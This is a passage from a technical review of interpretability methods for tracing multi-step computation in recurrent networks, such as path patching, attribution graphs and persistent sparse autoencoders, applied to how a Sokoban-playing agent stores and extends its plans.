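The total influence of a huge number of paths can be easy to calculate. Suppose each link has a known strength, and a path's strength is the product of its links' strengths. To add up all 6,561 paths in the eight-step example, one can start with the three features at the first step and calculate the total that reaches each feature at the second. These three totals are enough to calculate the next three, and so on. Each move to the next step takes nine multiplications, so all seven moves take 63, one for each link. If we ignore squares and gates, the same method takes about 8,000 multiplications to add up the 32^9 channel sequences in a DRC.

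The standard algorithm for training neural networks uses the same shortcut to calculate how a small change in any activation would affect the output. Multi-hop measures and attribution graphs, two ways of tracing influence through several steps, also avoid listing every path. However, the strength of a link in a gated network depends on the current activations, so the result holds only for one input and small changes around it. Strong positive and negative paths can also cancel, leaving a total close to zero.

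### When a few paths do most of the work

If a few paths carried most of the influence, the rest would hardly matter. Lu and colleagues found some evidence of this in their language model. Along the strongest path, information about the subject always entered the second layer's memory and stayed there until the verb. Two of the 650 units in that memory were consistently the most important.

But the strongest path's share of the positive influence fell as the sentence grew longer. For singular subjects it was 47% with no words in between, 10% with a phrase and 7% with a phrase and an adverb. For plural subjects the shares were 33%, 5% and 3%. Even the smallest shares are large for a single path, since the longest sentences had over 40,000 paths. Lu and colleagues expect the share to fall further in longer contexts.

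They also tested whether the model needed this path. When they replaced the activations along it with average values, the model chose the correct verb form about half the time, which is close to guessing. When they kept this path and replaced the other gates' activations with average values, the model was right about 70% of the time, compared with 87% to 96% for the complete model. The model needs the strongest path, but that path alone isn't enough for full performance.

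#### A network with over a billion paths

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, measured how much of a network's output comes from each path. They start with a baseline input, such as a black image, and gradually change it into the real one. At each stage they multiply the strengths of the links along a path, then add up the products over all stages. The contributions of all paths sum exactly to the change in the output. The measure for a single path is mathematically the same as Lu and colleagues', but Liu and colleagues show how to combine it consistently for units, links and larger parts of a network.

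One of their networks recognises handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 128 units. With 784 input pixels, there are 784 × 128³, or about 1.64 billion, paths from a pixel to a particular output. Fewer than 0.1% of these paths account for half of the output, compared with around 1% of the links between two layers or nearly 10% of the units in a layer.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the computation is much sparser at the level of paths. That is true in percentage terms, but 0.1% of the paths is still about 1.6 million, whereas 10% of a layer is only 13 units and 1% of the links between two hidden layers is about 160. An explanation could involve a tiny share of the paths and still be far too long for anyone to read. Even when a set of paths covers half the output, the other paths can still matter, since they can include large positive and negative contributions that cancel.

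#### Why greedy search misses important paths

An obvious shortcut is to find the most important units in each layer and examine only the paths through them. Liu and colleagues use a small network that computes d = a + b − ab to show how this can go wrong. One hidden unit, c, calculates the product ab, and both inputs also affect the output directly. If a = 1 and b = 2, the output is 1, and the four paths contribute as follows:

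| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| a → d | 1 |
| a → c → d | −1 |
| b → c → d | −1 |
| b → d | 2 |

The total contribution of a is zero, so a search that kept only inputs with large total contributions would discard a and both of its paths, even though setting a to zero would change the output from 1 to 2. The joint effect of a and b is −ab, or −2. The method splits this effect equally between the two paths through c, so the individual path contributions don't show that it depends on both inputs.

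The digit network showed the same kind of cancellation. One unit in the first hidden layer was active for images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the output for 3, because its 16,384 onward paths included strong positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. To find all the strongest paths, a greedy search based on links had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested, and a search based on units had to list about 10,000 times as many.

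Liu and colleagues' algorithm resembles A*. For each partly built path, it calculates an upper limit on how strong any completed version could be, and it extends the path with the highest limit first. When a completed path is stronger than every remaining limit, it must be the strongest path not yet found. In a 12-layer network with about 1.5×10^28 paths, the algorithm found the strongest 100,000 in 11 minutes on a laptop. It isn't guaranteed to be fast on every network, and this run needed 80 GB of memory. It also doesn't measure how much of the output these paths explain, and in such a deep network 100,000 paths might explain very little.

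### Features that share units over time

All these counts assume researchers know what the n features are. A recurrent network can have more features than units, because it may represent the same fact differently depending on how long ago it received that information.

Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, studied this in small networks trained to repeat each input after a fixed delay. In the simplest version, an input adds a vector w to the network's state, and the network multiplies its state by a matrix W at each step. After s steps, the input appears in the state as W^s w. Its direction therefore changes with age, and a network that must remember more steps than it has units has to store inputs of different ages in overlapping directions. Sharma and colleagues call this temporal superposition.

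For example, a network with two units might rotate its state by 60 degrees at each step and repeat each input after three steps. A new input initially points directly away from the direction that produces the output. It is 120 degrees from that direction after one step, 60 after two, and 0 after three, when the network repeats it. After four steps, it is 60 degrees past that direction.

Sharma and colleagues describe two kinds of interference that can occur in such a network. Projection interference occurs when an input is two or four steps old. Its vector is then 60 degrees from the output direction, so it produces half of its full output at the wrong time. Composition interference occurs when two equal inputs, one two steps old and the other four, are present together. Their vectors add up to exactly the vector of an input that is three steps old, so the network repeats an input it never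 received.

A non-linear output can prevent some of this. If the network sets negative outputs to zero, inputs in the half of the space that points away from the output direction have no effect until they rotate towards it. Sharma and colleagues found that networks learn to store many inputs in that half when inputs are rare. When inputs are frequent, the same networks behave more like linear ones and spread the directions out.

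This makes links harder to interpret, because a strong link between two units may carry several stored facts at once, and its effect on each may depend on the fact's age. A probe trained to detect a wall that has just appeared in the input might also miss the same wall ten ticks later. Overlapping features may be less of a problem in the Sokoban network, where many individual channels have a clear meaning and sparse autoencoders added little to them. The board also stays visible at every tick, so the network doesn't have to store where the walls are. But it does have to store its plans, and nobody has measured how much plans of different ages overlap in its activations.

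### What is proved, bounded or unmeasured

The path formula n^T is exact for an unrolled network in which every feature connects to every feature at the next step. For grids of whole layers, the number of routes also provably grows exponentially when depth and time increase together. Lizaire and colleagues prove that additional layers allow more complex multiplicative functions, but only for networks without other non-linearities. None of these results shows that a trained network uses the routes or functions available to it.

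The count of roughly 2^(nT) joint interactions is only an upper bound on what a researcher might have to consider. The degree of 19,683 for a DRC is also an upper bound, for a simplified version of its equations. The 32^9 channel sequences exist as connections, but many may have no noticeable effect, so their number is an upper bound on the number of paths that matter. The 3×3 convolutions limit how far influence can spread through the recurrent layers, but it may spread less far in practice.

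No one has measured how many paths a planning agent relies on, or how that number grows as the agent plans further ahead. Lu and colleagues studied grammar, and Liu and colleagues studied image classifiers and a model of the retina. Oozeer and colleagues studied agents, but not how interactions build up over time steps.

Researchers could make this measurement with a pair of Sokoban levels that differ only in one distant wall. They could unroll the DRC, use the level without the wall as the baseline, and measure which paths change the agent's preference between two first pushes. They would probably have to group the paths by channel to keep the number manageable, although Liu and colleagues say that grouping units makes it harder to calculate useful limits for their search. Repeating the test with the wall further away would show whether the number of important paths grows with each additional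 tick or stays small because the network repeats the same few operations.

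## Methods for tracing a computation across steps

Researchers trace a computation by following an effect through its intermediate steps, for example from a distant wall on a Sokoban board, through several ticks, to the agent's first push. Most methods for doing this come from work on language models, and few researchers have tried them on reinforcement-learning policies. The methods measure different things, so two of them can give conflicting results for the same network.

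### A network with two units

Suppose a network has two units and no non-linearities. At every step it updates them as follows:

h₁(t+1) = W11 h₁(t) + W12 h₂(t)

h₂(t+1) = W21 h₁(t) + W22 h₂(t)

Let W11 = 0.5, W12 = 0.5, W21 = 0 and W22 = 1. If an experimenter raises unit 2 by 1, the change reaches unit 1 two steps later by two paths:

- Unit 2 affects unit 1 at the first step, and unit 1 keeps half of the effect at the second. This path is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
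- Unit 2 keeps the change for one step and then passes half of it to unit 1. This path is worth 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The total effect is 0.75. If W11 is −1 instead, unit 1 reverses its sign at every step. The first path then contributes −0.5, the second still contributes 0.5, and the total effect is zero.

A researcher who measured only this total would correctly report that raising unit 2 doesn't change unit 1 two steps later, but would miss the two paths whose effects cancel. If something blocked one path, as a closed gate might in a DRC, the other's effect would appear. The result also depends on the number of steps, because the change in unit 1 is 0.5 after one step, zero after two and 0.5 again after three.

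### Activation and path patching

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a Sokoban level with and without a distant wall. The experimenter records the network's activations on one input, then runs it on the other and replaces one activation with the recorded value. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, write the effect of an activation a as

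IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean).

Here m is any number calculated from the network's output, such as the difference between its scores for two possible pushes. The notation do(a = a_patch) means the experimenter sets a to its value from the other run.

In a recurrent network, the experimenter chooses which tick to patch, as well as which layer, channel and square. Patching each square separately at each tick produces a map of the effects for every tick. If information about the wall spreads back along the planned route, patches near the wall should have the largest effects at early ticks, and patches near the box at later ones.

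Each patch requires its own run, so patching each of the 19,200 numbers in the DRC's recurrent state separately, at each of the three ticks before an action, takes 57,600 runs. That is feasible for such a small network, and patching whole channels takes only 576 runs. But single patches don't show joint effects, and testing every pair of those 57,600 patches would take about 1.7 billion runs.

Path patching changes the value one feature passes to another while everything else receives the original value. In the two-unit network with W11 = −1, the experimenter could give unit 1 the raised value of unit 2 at the first step but leave unit 2's own memory unchanged. Unit 1 would then change by −0.5 after two steps, although ordinary patching of unit 2 has no effect. Patching each unit separately after the first step would also reveal both paths in this network, because each passes through a different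 unit. In a larger network many paths share a unit, so the experimenter has to specify which links to patch. A DRC has too many paths to test them all, so path patching is more useful for checking a proposed explanation than for finding one.

Patching also shares the weaknesses of other edits. It may leave the network with a route planned for one board while its input shows another, and the network's other layers or the input may restore what the patch replaced.

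Researchers have used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, on a chess network that learned by playing against itself. The main interventions on the Sokoban agents instead added probe directions or overwrote channels. Patching the Sokoban agent tick by tick would be a natural next experiment, since the network is small and pairs of levels that differ in one wall are easy to make.

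### Gradients as a shortcut

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches at once:

estimated effect = ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean)

The gradient ∇ₐm measures how much the output m changes per small change in a. Computing the estimates for every activation takes two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass.

Attribution patching assumes that the gradient stays the same from a_clean to a_patch. Suppose the output is max(0, a − 1), with a_clean = 0 and a_patch = 2. Patching raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at a = 0 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect.

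Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.2 to 2, the gradient is 0 at five of them and 1 at the other five. Multiplying the average of 0.5 by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. This requires ten backward passes instead of one. The improvement should matter for a DRC, because a nearly closed gate has a gradient close to zero even if opening it would change the agent's move.

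*RelP* (2025), short for relevance patching, keeps the single backward pass but replaces the ordinary gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing an output among the activations that produced it. It was tested on eight language models, with 100 prompts each, all from one task in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Its estimates agreed more closely with activation patching than those of attribution patching did. This is encouraging for transformers, but it doesn't show how well the method would work over many ticks of a gated recurrent network.

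#### An agent that plays CoinRun

In 2020, researchers applied integrated gradients to a convolutional agent that played the platform game CoinRun. They gave the agent no memory so that they could study one frame at a time. The agent's value output estimated its discounted chance of collecting the coin.

The researchers raised the activations of one hidden layer from zero to their real values in ten stages and divided the resulting change in the value estimate among the layer's channels and positions. They then combined the channels into a small number of features, some of which clearly corresponded to coins, buzzsaws or enemies. In one frame, the ten strongest combinations of feature and position accounted for over 80% of the total absolute attribution.

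The researchers tested the buzzsaw feature by editing the weights so that the next layer could no longer read it. Across 10,000 levels, the agent's losses to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while its losses to enemies barely changed. The edited agent still had some other way of detecting buzzsaws, since it lost fewer levels to them than the 32.20% that the unedited agent lost when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible.

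This is good evidence that the agent uses the feature to avoid buzzsaws, but it has little bearing on planning. The method showed which visible objects raised or lowered the value estimate in a single frame. The agent had no memory, so the method couldn't have found a plan carried from one frame to the next. The researchers left open how to interpret the hidden states of agents with memory.

The same calculation can run backwards through the ticks of a recurrent agent. Liu and colleagues extend this with path contributions, which are integrated gradients calculated along individual paths. For Sokoban, the same level without the wall would again be a better baseline than zero.

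### Jacobians and multi-hop measures

Gradients can also link two moments inside a network. The Jacobian J_t contains the effect of a small change in each number of the state at step t on each number at step t+1. Multiplying the Jacobians gives the effect over a longer stretch:

∂h_T / ∂h_0 = J_{T−1} ⋯ J_1 J_0

In the two-unit network every Jacobian is W, so the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 after two steps is an entry of W². That entry is 0.75 in the first version and zero in the second, so a product of Jacobians also fails to show paths that cancel.

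For a DRC on a 10×10 board, the Jacobian for a single tick has about 369 million entries. To explain only one output, a researcher can use the backward pass from standard training instead of calculating them all. This works for any recurrent policy, but the result still holds only for small changes on one particular board.

Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, use only the weights, so their results don't depend on a particular input. (This is a different group from the Sharma and colleagues who studied temporal superposition.) They put the connections between all input, hidden and output units into one matrix W. An entry of W^k then adds up every route with k links from one unit to another, where each route is worth the product of its weights. To summarise routes of different lengths, they calculate

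R = Σ (αW/λ)^k, for k from 2 to L + 1.

L is the number of time steps in the task, λ scales the weights by the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and α, set to 0.8, makes longer routes count for less. The sum starts at two because the shortest route goes from an input to a hidden unit and then to an output.

They trained ten small recurrent networks on each of four tasks for which they could work out the ideal map from inputs to outputs. In a task that required averaging noisy inputs within each of four groups, R had a correlation of 0.99 with the ideal map, compared with 0.24 for the weights between hidden units. In a task that required multiplying the averages of different groups, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.03.

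These comparisons understate how informative the weights are. Hidden units have no natural order, so the matrix of connections between them need not look like a map from inputs to outputs, even in a network that keeps the groups perfectly separate. The high correlation on the multiplication task also doesn't show that R captured any multiplication. The ideal map for that task is an average over many inputs, in which the effects of the products cancel out and only the first group's effect on the first output remains.

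The results for separate route lengths are more useful for studying computation over time. In another task, the network received a signal at every second step and noise at the others. A route with k links carries input that arrived k − 2 steps before the output. The expected grouping of inputs appeared clearly in W^k when k matched the signal steps and mostly disappeared when k matched the noise steps. A similar analysis of a planning agent might show how many ticks its weights need to carry information from one part of the board to another.

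However, a DRC has no single matrix W to raise to a power, because the strength of each connection depends on gates that change from tick to tick. Averaging the gate values would give one matrix but lose the conditions under which the agent chooses one route over another. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca tested their measure only on small networks trained by supervised learning, and describe extending it to deeper architectures as an open problem.

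Training networks with a penalty on R also reduced the strength of the multi-step routes. On both tasks tested, the best of these networks made smaller errors than the best networks trained with a standard penalty on individual weights. If the benefit carries over to reinforcement learning, an agent trained this way might have fewer important routes to trace.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to follow chains of features through transformer language models. A transformer processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons called MLPs transform the information at each token. The method has four stages:

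1. **Train a replacement for the MLPs.** This is a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparse features. Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
2. **Match the original model on one prompt.** The researchers freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they had in the original model. They also add error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.
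3. **Calculate the links.** With those parts frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions. The contribution of feature s to feature t is a_s × w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection.
4. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers keep only the features and links with the most influence on the output.

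By default, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Training the transcoder takes the most computation, but researchers can then reuse it for any number of prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues decide what to keep by adding up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes, with a formula much like the one for R. They first make every link positive and scale the links into each node to sum to 1, so paths cannot cancel. In the two-unit network with W11 = −1, if unit 2 starts at 1 and unit 1 at 0, unit 2 has an influence score of 1, the highest possible, on the value of unit 1 two steps later. The graph would therefore keep both paths, but the score would not show that their total effect is zero.

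#### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph describes the replacement model on one prompt, and the original model may work differently. Without error terms, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model reproduced that model's most likely next token only half the time. Adding error terms forces a match, but the graph does not show where those errors come from.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by suppressing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in both models. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. This is a concern for recurrent agents such as the DRC, which performs nine layer updates for every action.

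Freezing attention also removes part of the explanation. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that depended on attention.

The gates of a DRC would cause a similar problem. If researchers froze them at their actual values, many of the remaining effects would be additive. But the gates are essential to the agent's play, and the graph wouldn't show why a gate let a planned route grow in one direction and stopped it in another.

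Attribution graphs also normally include only active features, which makes it hard to explain why a feature is inactive. This may matter a great deal for a planning agent. When a wall blocks a route and the network abandons it, the features for that route become inactive, so a graph of the final decision would omit the rejected plan. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts to find inactive features, and researchers could compare pairs of Sokoban levels in the same way.

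Cross-layer features can also hide repetition. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven links between Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. Shorter chains are easier to read, but researchers studying a recurrent planner may want to see the repeated steps.

#### A replication on GPT-2

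*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested circuit tracing on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In the task Goodfire chose, the model is given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and has to complete the second year so that it is later than the first. Other researchers had already partly explained how the model does this by finding neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

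Goodfire's transcoder had 589,824 features and predicted the same next token as the original model 59% of the time. The graph for the 1711 sentence included several influential features that promoted larger numbers, which broadly agrees with the earlier work. But one of the most influential features promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 1711, and a third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

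The method found relevant features with little manual work, but its explanation was less tidy than the known one, perhaps partly because Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt. A feature that works only for 1711 would appear important in that prompt's graph but be missing from most others. Similarly, a Sokoban researcher who traced only one level could mistake a local shortcut for the agent's general method.

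### Features with their own timescales

Some features remain relevant for one step and others for hundreds. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, try to measure this difference. They are a different group from the Luo and colleagues who studied unused representations in agents. Ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) analyse the activations at each token separately, while theirs gives each feature j a state that carries over:

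h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

Here a_j(t) is the feature's new activation at token t, and λ_j, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old state remains. Training adjusts each feature's λ_j to improve the SAE's reconstruction of the language model's activations. This adds only one parameter per feature, about 16,000 in total.

Most features were short-lived. In the smallest model, the median λ was about 0.13, so a typical feature lost about 87% of its state at the next token unless it became active again. A small group lasted much longer. In a test on a larger model, a probe that used only the slowest-decaying 1% of features identified the subject of the text almost as well as one that used all of them (0.80 versus 0.83, where 0.5 is chance). A probe that used a random 1% scored 0.56.

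Each feature's state carries forward only its own past, so the method has no term for one feature affecting another. In the two-unit network, it could represent unit 1 keeping half of its value and unit 2 keeping nearly all of its own. But the connection from unit 2 to unit 1 would show up only as new activity in unit 1. The method also couldn't represent W11 = −1, since λ cannot be negative.

#### Testing interactions between features

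The researchers ran two tests of whether interactions across features matter. For the first, they identified each feature's "partners", the eight features that most often became active within 16 tokens of it. The partners were more active when a new document continued the previous document's subject than when the subject changed, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens. Randomly chosen features with similar timescales showed no such difference. The partners evidently relate to the same topics, but the text could be activating them all, so this doesn't show that they activate one another.

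The second test was a more direct check for effects of one feature on another. The researchers took an ordinary SAE and let each past feature help reconstruct later activations, both along its own direction and along those of eight others. Reconstruction improved more when these eight were the features with the most similar directions than when they were the feature's eight partners. The partners did only slightly better than random features whose directions overlapped equally with the original feature's. Most of the useful information from the past therefore lay along each feature's own direction.

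If this held for planning agents, they would be much easier to study, because researchers could follow each feature separately. It probably doesn't hold for the Sokoban agent, because a planned route grows when one feature (an arrow on one square) leads to another (an arrow on the next). The test also allowed only for additive effects, so it could have missed features that matter only in combination. And it measured how well past features predict later activations in language models, not what causes those activations.

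### A test for planning in language models

The methods above trace any influence, whether or not the network plans. Nainani and colleagues developed a test specifically for planning. It builds on an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different second line ending in "habit".

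The test applies two criteria to a feature that is active before the model produces some later token:

- **Future-token encoding.** The later token is among those that the feature most strongly promotes when one applies the model's output weights directly to the feature's direction.
- **Precursor influence.** Subtracting the feature's direction at the earlier position changes the next token and at least one token on the way to the later one, and the later token no longer appears.

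A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. A feature that encodes the later token but has an effect only immediately before the model produces that token counts as improvisation. The researchers label a case "can't say" when the token already appears in the prompt or when the edit makes the output nonsensical.

Testing every feature at every position would take a lot of computation. Nainani and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a 100-token prompt would require around 42 million tests. (They give a figure ten times smaller, apparently because of a multiplication error.) To reduce the number of tests, they first find a set of 20,000 to 30,000 features at particular positions that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction. They keep the features that encode a later token, group those that encode the same token, and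 edit each group as a whole. For each group where the edit works, they then move backwards through the positions to find the earliest one at which it still works.

#### Results

On the couplet, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the test found no planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word. The researchers also tested 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma had solved, and classified 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. This may mean that instruction tuning improves planning, as Nainani and colleagues suggest, but the planning tasks may simply have been harder.

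Their clearest example is a program that had to sort pairs by their second element. After writing "sorted(marks", the model normally adds a comma and then specifies element 1, which is the second because Python counts from zero. When the researchers suppressed features for "1" at the word "sorted", the model closed the bracket without specifying an element.

In a less convincing example, the model had to write a formula for tetrahedral numbers that contains the factor (n + 2). The test traced the plan for the "2" back to a feature at the word "find", at the start of the instructions. That word comes before the prompt says which number to find. A model of this kind can't use later tokens when it processes an earlier one, so the feature couldn't have encoded a plan for this formula. Suppressing it changed the program, but presumably for some other reason. A feature can therefore meet both criteria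 without being part of a plan.

#### A version for action sequences

A Sokoban version of this test should target a specific event, such as a box leaving a certain square to the left, rather than a move. A language model chooses from many thousands of tokens and may use a particular word only once in its answer, but a Sokoban agent has only four moves and will probably use all of them again. Testing whether an edit removes "up" from the rest of the episode therefore makes little sense. The probes and channels for box directions already represent such events, so they could replace the output weights in the first criterion.

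The second criterion would also have to change, because it requires the edit to alter the very next token, and two different plans in Sokoban may begin with the same few steps. An edit that changes some action before the target event would be enough. Bush and colleagues came close to this in their Cutoff experiment, where they added an arrow for a later step and the agent changed an earlier push.

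If the target event no longer occurs, that alone would also be weak evidence, because the changed push alters the board and may make the event impossible whether or not the agent still intends it. An experimenter could control for this by forcing the same changed push in a second run without editing the plan. If the agent brings about the event another way in the second run but not in the first, the edit must have affected more than a single move.

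A result would count as "can't say" if an observation-only probe can predict the event, or if the agent plays erratically after the edit. Random edits of the same size would help identify the second case. The experimenter should also repeat the test at different ticks to show when the network settles on the event and whether that happens before the agent's first move.

### Matching the method to the question

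| Question | Method | What the answer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does this activation affect the output at this tick? | Activation patching | Joint effects, and information stored in several places |
| Does the effect pass through this particular link? | Path patching | Paths the experimenter didn't think to test |
| Which activations are worth patching? | Attribution patching or RelP | Effects that the approximation gets wrong |
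| How much did each feature contribute to this output? | Integrated gradients | How the features came to be active, and effects that depend on the chosen baseline |
| What would a small change do several ticks later? | Product of Jacobians | Cancelling paths and the effects of large changes |
| Which routes and delays do the weights allow? | Multi-hop measures | Cancelling paths, and gates that open or close a route |
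| Which chain of features led to this output on this input? | Attribution graph | Frozen parts of the network, inactive features and other inputs |
| How long does a feature stay relevant? | Persistent SAE | Effects of one feature on another |
| Does the network represent a later event and act to bring it about? | Future-token encoding and precursor influence, adapted to actions | Plans too abstract to name a particular event |

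## Reading the Sokoban agent's algorithm from its weights

Editing a decoded plan can show that a Sokoban agent uses it, but not how the network made it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the answer in the weights of the agent trained for 2 billion steps. Without using probes, they examined each of the network's 96 output channels separately, then studied the convolutional kernels that connect them. They later revised the paper and renamed it *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

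The weights are the same on every board, so an explanation based on them should also apply to untested levels. An attribution graph, by contrast, describes what the network did on one input.

### From probes to single channels

A probe combines many channels, including some that the network doesn't use but that correlate with ones it does. Taufeeque and colleagues instead watched each channel while the agent played, guessed what it represented and tested the guess. They labeled 75 of the 96 channels.

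| Group | Channels | What each channel represents |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next action, marked at its own square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next action, marked on every square |
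| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, in some cases also boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups contain 59 channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call *path channels* because together they hold the routes of the boxes and the agent. If a "box right" channel is strongly active on a square, the agent will push a box right from there. (In some channels, a strongly negative value has this meaning.)

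The network has several channels for each direction, partly because short-term channels represent roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels represent steps 10 to 50. Taufeeque and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the channels predict future moves. This is the probability that a channel is more active on a randomly chosen square where the move will happen than on one where it won't, so guessing scores 50%. Together, the channels scored above 95% for moves up to 50 steps ahead.

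The network needs both long-term and short-term channels when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the first box will go right and the second down. The long-term "down" channel is active on the square well before the first box gets there, but the short-term "right" channel keeps the short-term "down" channel inactive by holding its gate j, which controls how much new content enters the memory, nearly closed. Once the first box has moved on, the short-term "right" channel becomes inactive, the gate opens, and "down" passes from the long-term channel into the short-term one. The direction probes could not have shown this because their labels recorded only the next move at each square.

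Because people assigned the channel labels, Taufeeque and colleagues checked them by regression. They predicted each channel's activations from five features of the current board and twelve features of future moves. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 66% for box-movement channels, 51% for agent-movement channels and 48% for combined path channels. With the board features alone, the correlations were 21%, 13% and 23%, so the path channels evidently carry information about future moves.

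The unlabelled channels reached 40%, compared with 16% from the board alone, so many of them also seem to carry such information. Path channels are less distinct from the rest than the grouping makes them look, and the unlabelled channels may hold parts of the plan in a form people don't recognise.

### Removing and editing the path channels

If the path channels store the agent's plan, the agent should play worse when it can't carry their contents from one step to the next. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the network on the previous observation with an empty memory and replaced the stored contents of a chosen group of channels with the result. Those channels then held only what the network could compute in a single step.

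| Channels that lose their older contents | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row controls for the number of channels. The solve rate fell about four times as much as when the 37 other channels lost their contents. This is despite the network having several path channels for each direction, so the 22 left intact could have made up for some of the loss. Most of what the agent needs to remember is therefore in the path channels.

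The smaller fall of 10.5% suggests that some other channels store something useful over time, since the network can probably recompute the target locations and the next action within one step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the unlabelled channels contain heuristics for choosing moves on difficult levels.

They also edited the channels directly to make the agent take a different action than it would have chosen. They did this on 10,000 steps of play and compared the results with those of the earlier edits based on probes.

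| What the experimenters edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels only | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

The probe scores in this comparison are best-case, and the channel scores appear to be too, so 88.1% does not mean that this share of individual edits had the intended effect. The channels beat the box probe by only 3.8 points, and each figure has a margin of error of more than two points. The two experiments may also have used levels of different difficulty. The improvement for agent directions is much larger and harder to dismiss.

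The 99.7% is the highest score, but it isn't the best evidence of planning. The pooled next-action channels come at the end of a chain that turns the plan into a move:

1. The agent-movement channels copy the box routes, shifted by one square, because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. They also work out how the agent will walk to each box.
2. The grid next-action channels pick out the part of the agent's route that lies on its current square.
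3. The pooled channels spread this action over the whole board, and the final block of the network reads it from them.

A policy that acted purely by habit would also need a last link like this. The score for the movement channels is better evidence of planning because these channels also hold moves the agent won't make until much later. But the experiment measured only the agent's immediate action, so it doesn't show how editing a distant part of the route would affect play.

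### How a route grows

A kernel in the recurrent layers is a 3×3 grid of weights that connects one channel to another and determines how much each square in a small neighbourhood contributes to the square in the middle. If a kernel from a "box right" channel to itself or to another "box right" channel has its largest weight on the left-hand neighbour, activity on one square raises activity on the square to its right. This extends the route forwards, since a box pushed right arrives on the next square and by default continues in the same direction.

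If the largest weight is on the right-hand neighbour instead, the route grows backwards. Before the agent can push a box right from a certain square, the box must get there, and a push from the square to the left would bring it there. Taufeeque and colleagues found separate kernels for forward and backward growth, which they call *plan-extension kernels*, as well as turning kernels that connect channels for different directions. The turning kernels have smaller weights, so a route usually continues straight and turns only when it can't go on.

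The encoder's weights start the routes. The encoder has no non-linearities, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply its weights into those of the next layer to get a single 9×9 kernel from the board image to each gate. For "box right", these kernels activate squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target. Other signals stop the routes from growing. For example, when an extension kernel extends a route onto a target, the encoder and the entity channels contribute negative values at that square, which cancel the extension.

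#### A corridor with a box and a target

Suppose a box stands on square 0 of a straight corridor and a target lies six squares to the right, on square 6. The agent has to push the box right from each of squares 0 to 5. In an idealised version of the network, the encoder activates "box right" on squares 0 and 5, and at every update each active square activates its neighbours. A `>` marks an active square:

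```
square       0 1 2 3 4 5
start        > · · · · >
1 update     > > · · > >
2 updates    > > > > > >
```

Routes growing from both the box and the target meet after two updates, while a route growing from the box alone would take five. In the real network, the values are graded, the encoder can activate several squares at once, and routes grow in all three layers. On a 20×20 level, the routes had spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

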